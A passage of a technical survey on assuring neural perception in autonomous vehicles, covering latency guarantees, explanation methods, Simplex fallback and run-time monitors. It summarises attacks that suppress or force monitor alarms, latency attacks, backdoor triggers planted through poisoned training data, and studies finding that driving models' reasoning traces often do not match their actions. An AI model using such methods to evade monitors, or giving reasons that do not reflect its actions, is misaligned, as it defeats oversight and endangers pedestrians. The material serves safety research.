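The joint guarantee limits a probability over encounters, which the developer can estimate beforehand, so it does not require a certificate for every frame on the road. Suppose a verifier tries to prove that the detector is correct for every permitted attack on 1,000 independently drawn frames, and fails on 50. The developer can then claim α = 0.07 with more than 95% confidence, however long the proofs took. The vehicle runs the same network with no extra computation.

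The combined guarantee holds only if the vehicle runs exactly the network that the verifier analysed and if the attacker cannot choose the encounter. The vehicle also does not learn which frames the proof would fail on, so it cannot slow down for them. With smoothing, the vehicle would still have to process noisy copies of every frame.

### How close published systems come

Nobody appears to have published a system with proven bounds on both accuracy and latency under attack. Gu and colleagues found no defence that limits the end-to-end effect of a latency attack, and none whose developers had tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. They describe AESOP, an attack on a pipeline of several models. With the standard remedies, the operator had to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

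Kalør and Ohtsuki come closest to a joint guarantee, but they do not consider an attacker. In their set-up, a device sends a compressed image to a server by radio, and the server returns a prediction set. The system chooses among four compression settings and three classifiers. The deadline was 150 milliseconds. The limits were 1% for lateness and 1% for errors among timely outputs, which together allow a total failure rate of 1.99%. In simulations with 30,000 ImageNet test images, the error rate stayed close to 1%. Lateness stayed within its limit except when the signal was so weak that no combination could meet it.

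The proof assumes independent frames, fixed computing times and a radio channel that varies at random in a known way. However, consecutive video frames are not independent, and computing times vary when the server is busy. The system can choose a classifier based on the speed of the channel, because that speed does not depend on what the image shows. It must not base the choice on the time left before the deadline, because that time depends on the size of the compressed image, and therefore on its content. A jammer who interferes only when a pedestrian appears would make the channel depend on the image content too.

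Two other papers each provide one half of the guarantee. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, studied a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. They state assurance as a probability distribution for the size of the estimate's error, regardless of when the estimate arrives. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) covers the timing half. It describes how to compile a network into C code that runs on a processor designed for predictable timing, so that an analyst can bound the code's running time without executing it.

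| Work | Accuracy | Time | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalør and Ohtsuki | error rate bounded | lateness bounded | nothing |
| Habib and Shihab | coverage bounded at every exit | measured only | change the load, but not the image |
| Huang and colleagues | not covered | lateness bounded | nothing |
| *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* | not covered | worst case bounded | choose any input |
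| Randomized smoothing, as timed by Lin and colleagues | certified for each image | measured only, far too slow | change the image within a budget |

For a small network, a developer could combine formal verification of the outputs with static timing analysis. Verifiers already handle the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which are plausibly small enough for static timing analysis too. If both analyses succeeded for the same network on the same processor, and the proof allowed for rounding, δ would be zero for the properties proved. Doing the same for a pedestrian detector is much harder, because neither analysis yet covers a full-size detector on a shared GPU.

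## Explanations after the fact and on demand

A guarantee on accuracy and latency limits how often the street vehicle misses a pedestrian. When it does miss one, people want to know why. The developer must decide how to produce an explanation and when to deliver it.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure that examines a decision after the vehicle has made it. A *built-in explanation* comes from the model itself, as part of the decision. Either kind can be *on-demand*, meaning that it is provided when a person asks for it, possibly while the vehicle is driving. Either can also be stored in a log for an inquiry. For example, a model might log a sentence about every manoeuvre, and these sentences might go unread until after a crash.

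*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies of systems meant to explain themselves, some on request and some whenever they detect an event that matters to the user. Most of the proposals are still concepts, and the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

### What operators, investigators and certifiers need

| Who asks | Typical question | Time available | What would help |
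|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Why has the vehicle stopped, and can it go on? | seconds | the camera image with the detector's boxes, and the rule that made the planner stop |
| Accident investigator | What caused the miss, and what would have prevented it? | days to months | an exact replay, and reruns with one condition changed |
| Certifier, who reviews the assurance case | Which conditions make the detector fail, and how often? | months, before release | the measured effect of each condition, and evidence that any explanations are sound |

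An operator can often learn why a vehicle has stopped without an analysis of the neural network. If the vehicle has stopped for a shadow, the operator can see this immediately from an image with a box labelled "pedestrian" around the shadow. The reason the network mistook the shadow for a person can be investigated later. A plausible but wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation, because the operator has little time to check it.

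### Recording enough to replay a decision

An investigator depends on what the vehicle recorded. UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving requires vehicles to carry a recorder that makes safety data available for oversight, as UN News (2026) reports. The regulation was adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or leaving the operating domain, as well as vehicle motion and sensor information around a collision. A correction to the draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the triggering event.

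Such records help to reconstruct an accident, but they may not be enough to rerun the detector and get the same output. For that, the investigator would also need:

- the exact pixels that the network received, because compressed video differs from them slightly;
- the version of the weights and of all the software;
- any random numbers, such as the noise used in randomized smoothing;
- the type of processor and number format, because rounding can change a borderline answer;
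- the tracker's list of objects before the first replayed frame;
- the original outputs, to check that the replay matches, and the time at which each one arrived.

A replay that omits the arrival times can be misleading. If the vehicle missed the pedestrian because another program delayed the detector, the same detector will find the pedestrian every time on the investigator's idle computer.

Fourteen seconds of uncompressed video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 2.6 gigabytes per camera. Storing that after each collision is feasible, but continuous recording would produce about 670 gigabytes an hour per camera. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), which gives the view of car-part suppliers, warns that retaining non-essential data would raise storage costs.

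A recorder that saves detailed data only after a collision also leaves out near misses, such as when an undetected pedestrian jumps out of the way. The detector failed in these cases too, and a developer needs records of them to estimate its failure rate. In March 2026 the UN working group was still clarifying what counts as a near miss and what recording them would contribute to safety.

### Saliency maps

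A *saliency map* gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its influence on the model's output, and is usually drawn as a heat map. Many methods use the gradient, the rate at which a score changes when each input changes slightly. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). In a neural network, computing the gradient takes one additional pass backwards through the layers. Methods that hide one region at a time are much slower, taking three seconds per map in the earlier example.

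A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network responded to in them. If the map highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may have responded to their shape, their colour or the kerb behind them. When the network misses a pedestrian, there is no bounding box to explain, so the investigator has to pick an internal score for that part of the image and investigate what kept it low.

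A saliency map may also have little to do with the model. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by randomising all the weights, either at once or cumulatively layer by layer, and by randomising single layers while leaving the others intact. Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples. Such maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces a person's outline whether or not the network has learned anything about people. They look convincing because people would also look at the outline.

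The finding does not apply to every method. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, although the results depended on how the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test, because the test's outcome depends on the task and the data. The study used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct region was known. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images.

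A developer can run the same tests on a pedestrian detector, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) does for several pre-trained detectors. Passing is only weak evidence that a map is correct, since the map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A stricter test is to hide the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls more than it does when the same number of other pixels are hidden. This test is also imperfect, because images with hidden pixels are unlike anything the network saw in training.

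### Shapley values

*Shapley values* divide a model's score among its input features. Let N be the set of n features and v(S) the score when the model has only the features in S, with neutral values in place of the others. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over every S ⊆ N without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change feature i makes when features are added in random order.

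Suppose a program combines camera and LiDAR data into a pedestrian score. The score is 0.1 with neither sensor, 0.5 with the camera alone, 0.3 with the LiDAR alone and 0.9 with both. The camera adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.5. The LiDAR adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both sensors and the score with neither.

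The values always add up in this way, but they depend on what the developer substitutes for a missing feature. For example, replacing the camera's input with a black image could give the camera a different value than replacing it with an average street scene.

An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, which would take almost nine hours at 30 milliseconds each. The widely used SHAP software therefore relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. Its usual output is a ranked list of features. If heavy rain darkens the image and the darkness hides the pedestrian, the list may include both rain and darkness without showing that the rain caused the darkness.

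### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is a changed version of a case with a different outcome. For example, the detector might have found the pedestrian if their coat had been lighter. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) point out that reproducing a failure and avoiding it require different explanations. A *sufficient* explanation is a smallest set of conditions that causes the failure by itself. A *necessary* explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents it.

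In one simulated crash, a car controlled by a neural network hits one of several obstacles on a track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it. An engineer who knew only the first set might move obstacle 3 and wrongly consider the problem solved.

To find a necessary explanation, Yaacov and colleagues remove random groups of obstacles and rerun the simulator. They rank an obstacle higher if removing it as part of a small group changed the outcome. They then remove obstacles in that order until the crash disappears, and put back any that did not need to be removed. With 15 to 19 obstacles and a limit of 400 simulator runs, generating a counterfactual took 7 to 27 minutes on average, depending on the track, which is acceptable in an inquiry but far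 too slow for an operator.

The method treats the controller as a black box, so an investigator could use it without access to the network's weights. But it needs a simulator that reproduces the failure for the same reason it originally occurred, which would be doubtful if the system had missed a pedestrian in fog.

Operators can get counterfactual answers much faster from a planner that follows explicit rules. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes a satellite scheduler that answers "why", "why not" and "what if" questions. If someone asks why an image request was rejected, the program makes the request mandatory and checks whether any schedule is still possible. If none is, it tries removing each constraint in turn and keeps only those whose removal would make a schedule possible. The remaining constraints are a minimal set of reasons for the rejection.

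Seven such explanations took 440 milliseconds in total, though a single one took 11.3 seconds in a test with 200 requests. Khan also tried a post-hoc program that inspected the finished schedule without using the solver. It gave an irrelevant cause for two of the seven rejected requests. For three others, it reported only a missing radio link on some satellites, although a lack of storage on another satellite had also helped block the request. All seven cases come from one small example designed to produce such combinations, and no operators took part. The approach could explain why a rule-based planner braked, but not why a neural network failed to detect a person.

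### Causal models

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each effect. It can predict what happens when somebody sets a variable to a value, which may differ from what happens when they only observe that value.

Suppose it rains in half of all encounters. The detector misses 5% of pedestrians in rain and 1% in dry weather, whatever they wear. In rain, 80% of pedestrians wear dark coats, but only 20% do in dry weather. The detector then misses 4.2% of people in dark coats and 1.8% of people in light ones. A developer who looked only at these figures might blame the coats. In a causal model with arrows from rain to both coats and misses, changing everyone's coat leaves the overall miss rate at 3%.

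Experts can draw the arrows from their knowledge of the system, or an algorithm can infer them from statistical dependencies in data. Either way, an incorrect or missing arrow can produce a precise but wrong answer.

### Reasoning traces from driving models

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and outputs text and a planned path. The text, called a *reasoning trace*, might state that the vehicle will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) argues that mismatches between explanation and action disappear if a model produces both in the same pass. The paper measured how well its model drove, but not whether the model's reasons matched its actions.

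Newer tests contradict the argument. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the text a model had written, fed it back and had the model plan again from the same images. To isolate the effect of changing the meaning or removing the text, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the remaining effect with how far the planned path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows results for three models on the same set of real driving events.

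| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ended on the side stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text agrees with its path most often, but rewriting its decision has the least effect. Agreement therefore does not show that the text caused the action. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path.

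Even a model that followed its text exactly might score well below 100%, because the scores are relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking them moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.3 metres on average, while changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a path by perhaps a metre. The last column may also be unfair to the Alpamayo models, because a vehicle that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up on the right.

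Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoid this problem by having people judge whether each path carries out the stated manoeuvre. They examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch can therefore be a useful warning even if the text is a poor explanation, although false alarms were common when Yu and colleagues automated this check.

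Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that the text had given as the reason for an action. Encouragingly, the models' new texts never cited the missing object, but the new paths did not always follow the new texts. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the best of 13 models correctly answered 70.6% of questions about causes in traffic scenes, compared with about 46% for guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths when the researchers posed hypothetical changes to the scene.

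In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the path while the reasoning text stayed the same or got worse. They also trained a model to write texts that fit the images, are internally consistent and match the path. A faithful model must pass all these checks, but they acknowledge that a model that computes its path without using the text could pass them too.

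Reasoning traces are also slow to produce. At the speed assumed earlier, even a 25-token sentence takes longer than the 0.3 seconds the street vehicle has to detect a pedestrian. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that save time by reasoning in hidden numerical states instead of words. These models leave no text for an investigator to read or edit, which makes it even harder to check whether the reasoning influenced the action.

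### Different explanations for the same decision

An explanation can change completely while the decision stays the same. Suppose the pedestrian score is the larger of two numbers, one measuring evidence of a head and the other evidence of legs. If the head number is 0.81 and the legs number is 0.80, the gradient attributes the whole score to the head. If noise raises the legs number to 0.82, the gradient attributes the whole score to the legs. The score rises by only 0.01, and the vehicle brakes in both cases. An attacker could make the same change deliberately to mislead whoever reads the explanation.

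Randomized smoothing can limit how much a saliency map changes when the image changes slightly. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the map as a segmentation and certifies each pixel's label against bounded changes to the image. The procedure is slow because it computes a map for every noisy copy of the image. At three seconds per map, 100 copies would take five minutes.

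The certificate proves that the map is stable, but it does not prove that the map is faithful, because even a procedure that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable.

### Certifying explanations separately

In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis proposed in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that explanations need their own certificates. They argue from two models that no ordinary test can tell apart. Let v be 1 if a certain sticker is in the scene and 0 otherwise, and suppose no test image contains the sticker.

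1. Model f ignores v. Model f′ computes the same score plus W × v, where W is a large number.
2. On every test image v is 0, so the two models give identical answers. Their accuracy, confidence and conformal coverage are identical too.
3. The gradient with respect to v is 0 for f and W for f′, so an explanation based on gradients differs.
4. When the sticker appears on the road, f′ makes errors that f does not.

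In a constructed example, both members of such a pair gave the same result on every test beforehand, but in use one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The sticker stands for a hidden trigger that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data.

Shakhovska and colleagues would certify a system only for conditions in which both its predictions and its explanations meet set limits. They tried this on a program that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. With only 300 training messages instead of 4,000, the program's explanations changed substantially, while its prediction sets still contained the right answer 91% of the time. When the program had enough training messages but the news had changed over several months, its prediction sets contained the right answer less often, while its explanations stayed nearly the same. Checking only the predictions or only the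 explanations would have missed one of these problems.

The argument shows that tests on ordinary data can miss a planted trigger, but a gradient can miss it too. Suppose f′ adds W × ReLU(v − 0.5) instead of W × v. On every image without the sticker, the added score and its gradient are both 0, so neither the output nor the explanation changes. The certificate also measures how far an explanation has drifted from a reference, so it cannot reveal a fault already present in the reference model. A behavioural test that included the sticker would expose the trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues accept this limit, since their theorem covers only what tests can establish before the conditions change.

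### Matching explanations to safety standards

Safety standards require particular kinds of evidence, and not every explanation can supply them. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the chip maker NVIDIA, derives 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 and groups them into seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. It then scores six classes of method by whether their type of output could satisfy each criterion, regardless of whether the content would be correct.

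| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal models | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning traces | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Saliency maps (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A satisfied criterion earns two points and a partly satisfied one earns one. Identifying hazards has four criteria: a directed chain from cause to effect, the size of the effect, control for confounding factors such as the rain in the coat example, and a list of triggering conditions. Structural causal models scored all eight points, while the best non-causal method, counterfactuals, scored three, a gap of 62.5% of the available points. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary when the gap is at least 30%. Investigating incidents and managing data each had a gap of 50%. At the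 other four stages, causal methods had no advantage.

These results depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They take "causal" to mean that a method must predict the effect of an intervention, although a standard might require only a well-reasoned account. They also assume that finding gaps in a dataset includes identifying which triggering conditions are too rare in it. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They did the scoring themselves, and a causal graph with wrong arrows gets the same score as a correct one.

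They then tried three of the methods on one of NVIDIA's driving models, using 1,996 real driving clips, both unaltered and with seven kinds of disturbance added at various strengths. The fitted causal graph linked brightness, darkness and random pixel noise to changes in the planned path, but it missed fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. With a less strict statistical threshold, the graph included fog but still missed the other three.

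Diagnosis went worse, with a program that tried to name the cause of a failure from its later symptoms being right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always naming the most common cause. In one case, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres as the vehicle approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the model's reasoning trace did not change. The trace changed in only 48% of all the disturbed cases with large changes in the path.

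A simple comparison of the path with and without each disturbance detected the effects of all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues class this as correlational evidence that can support a causal model but not replace it. That seems too modest, because they added the disturbances themselves and kept the clips otherwise the same. A difference in the path is therefore an experimental result, which is the most direct evidence of a cause. A fitted causal graph is more useful after a real accident, when nobody can rerun the scene without a disturbance such as rain.

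### The case for interpretable models

Many of these difficulties come from trying to explain a model that nobody can interpret. An alternative is to build an interpretable model. A linear model with two weights needs no separate explanation, and the reasons that Khan's scheduler outputs are the constraints it actually applied. Shakhovska and colleagues note that some researchers want to use only interpretable models for the highest-stakes decisions.

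For images, designing a model to be interpretable is a less complete alternative. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier designed to show people what each patch of an image contributes. The maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so they depend on what it has learned. They show where the evidence is but don't explain why it counts as evidence.

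The rest of the vehicle is easier to interpret. The street vehicle brakes after three detections, a rule that anyone can check against a log of bounding boxes and their arrival times. An investigator can then establish whether the detector, the tracker or the planner failed, even if the detector remains opaque. If a developer replaces the whole pipeline with one vision-language-action model, investigators can no longer do this, and the reasoning trace they get instead may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

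### The case for testing first

An explanation of one decision does not show how often the detector fails. A developer could have a convincing saliency map for every pedestrian in a test set and still need 2,995 successful encounters to support the 99.9% in the sample requirement.

Testing covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and explanations can suggest what to add. If the saliency maps for detected pedestrians mostly highlight the stripes of the crossing, for example, the developer could test the detector on people who cross elsewhere. If it misses 50 in 10,000 of them, compared with one in 10,000 at crossings, that difference belongs in the assurance case whether or not the maps were faithful. If the maps were misleading and the two rates are equal, the developer has lost only the time the test took, whereas relying on the maps without the test could lead to a pedestrian's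 death.

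## Fallback when a component misses its requirement

If the detector is late, uncertain or wrong on the road, an explanation will not come in time to prevent a collision. The vehicle needs a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour that it can switch to at once. For the street vehicle, the obvious fallback is to brake to a stop.

### The Simplex arrangement

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates fallback with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program runs first, with a timer. A small verified routine lets it reorder the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted, whatever the fast program does.

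The *Simplex* arrangement applies this to machines by combining a capable but unproven component, a simple verified one, and a switch that chooses between them. A moving machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the machine in a state from which the simple component can recover. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The first should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

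### When the switch must act

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that are safe. A vehicle that has not hit anything is in an acceptable state. It is in a safe, or *recoverable*, state only if the fallback can prevent a collision from then on. The street vehicle's brakes act after 0.3 seconds and slow it by 5 m/s². At speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle, its state is recoverable if

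d ≥ 0.3v + v²/10.

At 10 metres a second, d must be at least 13 metres. If the switch acted at 12 metres, the vehicle would still hit the obstacle at about 3 metres a second.

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), the switch predicts the state one time step ahead under the unproven component's command and lets the command through if that state is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The street vehicle moves 0.33 metres in one 33-millisecond step, so the switch has to trigger braking once the obstacle is less than 13.33 metres away.

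A cautious estimate of the states from which the fallback can recover restricts the learned component. For example, if the developer could only prove a braking rate of 2.5 m/s², the vehicle would have to start braking 23 metres from an obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by recalculating the recoverable region for the current situation and choosing among several fallback controllers.

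The developer also has to decide when to return control to the learned component. If control returns as soon as the state is recoverable again, the vehicle may alternate rapidly between braking and driving. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that avoid this by staying in fallback until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

### Finding obstacles without a neural network

The switching rule needs the distance to the obstacle, which the street vehicle normally gets from its detector. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the rule doesn't get that distance and can't trigger the switch.

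*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second way to find obstacles. A program measures the slope between neighbouring LiDAR points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and the program treats anything steeper than 10 degrees as an obstacle. It does not have to classify the obstacle. The paper proves from the geometry of the laser beams that the program finds every obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. If the program finds an obstacle in the vehicle's path that the detector has not reported, the vehicle brakes.

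The proof also gives a maximum speed. If the vehicle has D metres in which to stop, brakes at rate a, and takes at most L seconds to start braking, its speed must not exceed

√((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For the street vehicle, D is 16 metres (20 minus the 4-metre margin), a is 5 m/s², and L is 0.6 seconds, half for detection and half for the brakes. The limit is exactly 10 metres a second.

In recordings from 16 clear-weather drives, the program detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, by the strict criterion Bansal, Kim and colleagues had set. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none, attributing the differences to oversized labels or to objects that the program had split into several parts. This is encouraging, but the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later noise filtering,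 and only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the vehicle's path, although braking would still reduce the speed of impact.

### What can trigger the switch

Disagreement between the detector and the LiDAR program is one possible trigger. The table compares it with three others.

| Trigger | Example for the street vehicle | What it does not reveal |
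|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | three late outputs within nine frames | wrong outputs that arrive on time |
| Oversized prediction set | labels that call for different actions | a pedestrian for whom the detector produces no box |
| Unfamiliar input | an image unlike the training data | errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Disagreement between sensors | a LiDAR obstacle missing from the detector's list | an obstacle that both miss |

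The limit of three late outputs follows from the earlier allowance of two per encounter. A simple timer can enforce it, provided neither the timer nor the braking program has to wait for the overloaded processor.

### How well monitors work

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks a component during operation and raises an alarm when the component's output may be unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a detector that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The detector was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic images.

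| What the monitor checks | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the aircraft is on an approved approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Whether brightness and similar properties match the training images | 20% | 19% |
| Whether the detector's internal signals look normal | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of incorrect results as of correct ones. The first two monitors did only slightly better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first monitor, because the detector is not meant to work outside the approved path, even if its answer happens to be right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in a safety-critical system.

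Monitors for missed road users have similar problems. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses the internal signals of a LiDAR detector over four successive frames to predict whether it has missed an object ahead. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also flags 76% of the frames without one. To catch half, it still flags 24%. The difficulty is accuracy rather than speed, since the final stage takes only 0.16 milliseconds.

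Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) got better results in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* with a monitor that compares a camera detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose image model. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In the accepted images, it therefore still missed about one person in six without an alarm. In accepted images with rain, snow or fog, it found only 71.4% of the people. The average over six unfamiliar kinds of image was 34.2%, though these included cartoons and tattoos, which matter little to a vehicle.

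A monitor can also score well overall but perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a vehicle needs. *RAPT* (2026) reports that, in simulation, several robot monitors distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall but had trouble detecting abnormal behaviour when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of episodes.

### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker can suppress a monitor's alarm by making an unfamiliar image look familiar, or cause a false alarm by making a familiar image look unfamiliar. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) tested both attacks on monitors for small photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how often each monitor gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar image (a house number) a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

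| Training of the monitor | No attack | Alarm suppressed | Alarm forced | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 99.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Against suppressed alarms only (ATOM) | 98.9% | 51.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Against both (HALO) | 94.6% | 82.3% | 80.9% | 61.9% |

The monitor with the best score on unaltered images was useless under attack. HALO did much better, but it was little better than guessing when an attacker could alter both kinds of image. These attacks require digital access to the image.

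Forcing the street vehicle to stop may not require such access. An attacker could overload the tracker until its outputs are late, although a work budget would limit this. They could also send false LiDAR reflections or put a cardboard box in the road. The vehicle should stop for the box, so no improvement to the monitor would prevent that attack. The developer can only limit the consequences, for example by making sure the vehicle can drive around a stationary obstacle after stopping.

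### The cost of false alarms

At 30 frames a second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would raise 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. If each alarm caused an emergency stop, the vehicle would be useless, and drivers behind it might not brake in time. If one person an hour stepped into the vehicle's path and the detector missed one person in 1,000, even a monitor that caught every miss would raise about 108,000 false alarms for each correct one.

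If false alarms were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false stops to about one in 9,000 hours. But neighbouring frames look alike, and if false alarms came in runs of ten, there would still be about 11 false stops an hour. The rule would also delay a justified stop by two frames, during which the vehicle travels 0.67 metres. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms.

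False alarms can also lead people to stop using a system. Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore delayed the manoeuvre to within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

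### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex also stops too often, because its LiDAR program does not know where the lanes are. It may brake for a parked car beside the vehicle's path. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the learned and verified parts exchange information in two ways:

- Before the verified part overrides an unsafe plan, it sends the learned part the positions of the obstacles and asks for a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes only if that is unsafe too.
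- The learned part tells the verified part where the lanes are. The vehicle then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

They tested the second link in a driving simulator, in daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times in each situation.

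| System | Obstacle in the lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle near the lane. The completed runs with Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. The learned driving model could not accept obstacle positions from outside, so the researchers tested the first link in another simulator with a different planner. There, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes with an undetected obstacle in its lane. Nobody has yet tested the two links together.

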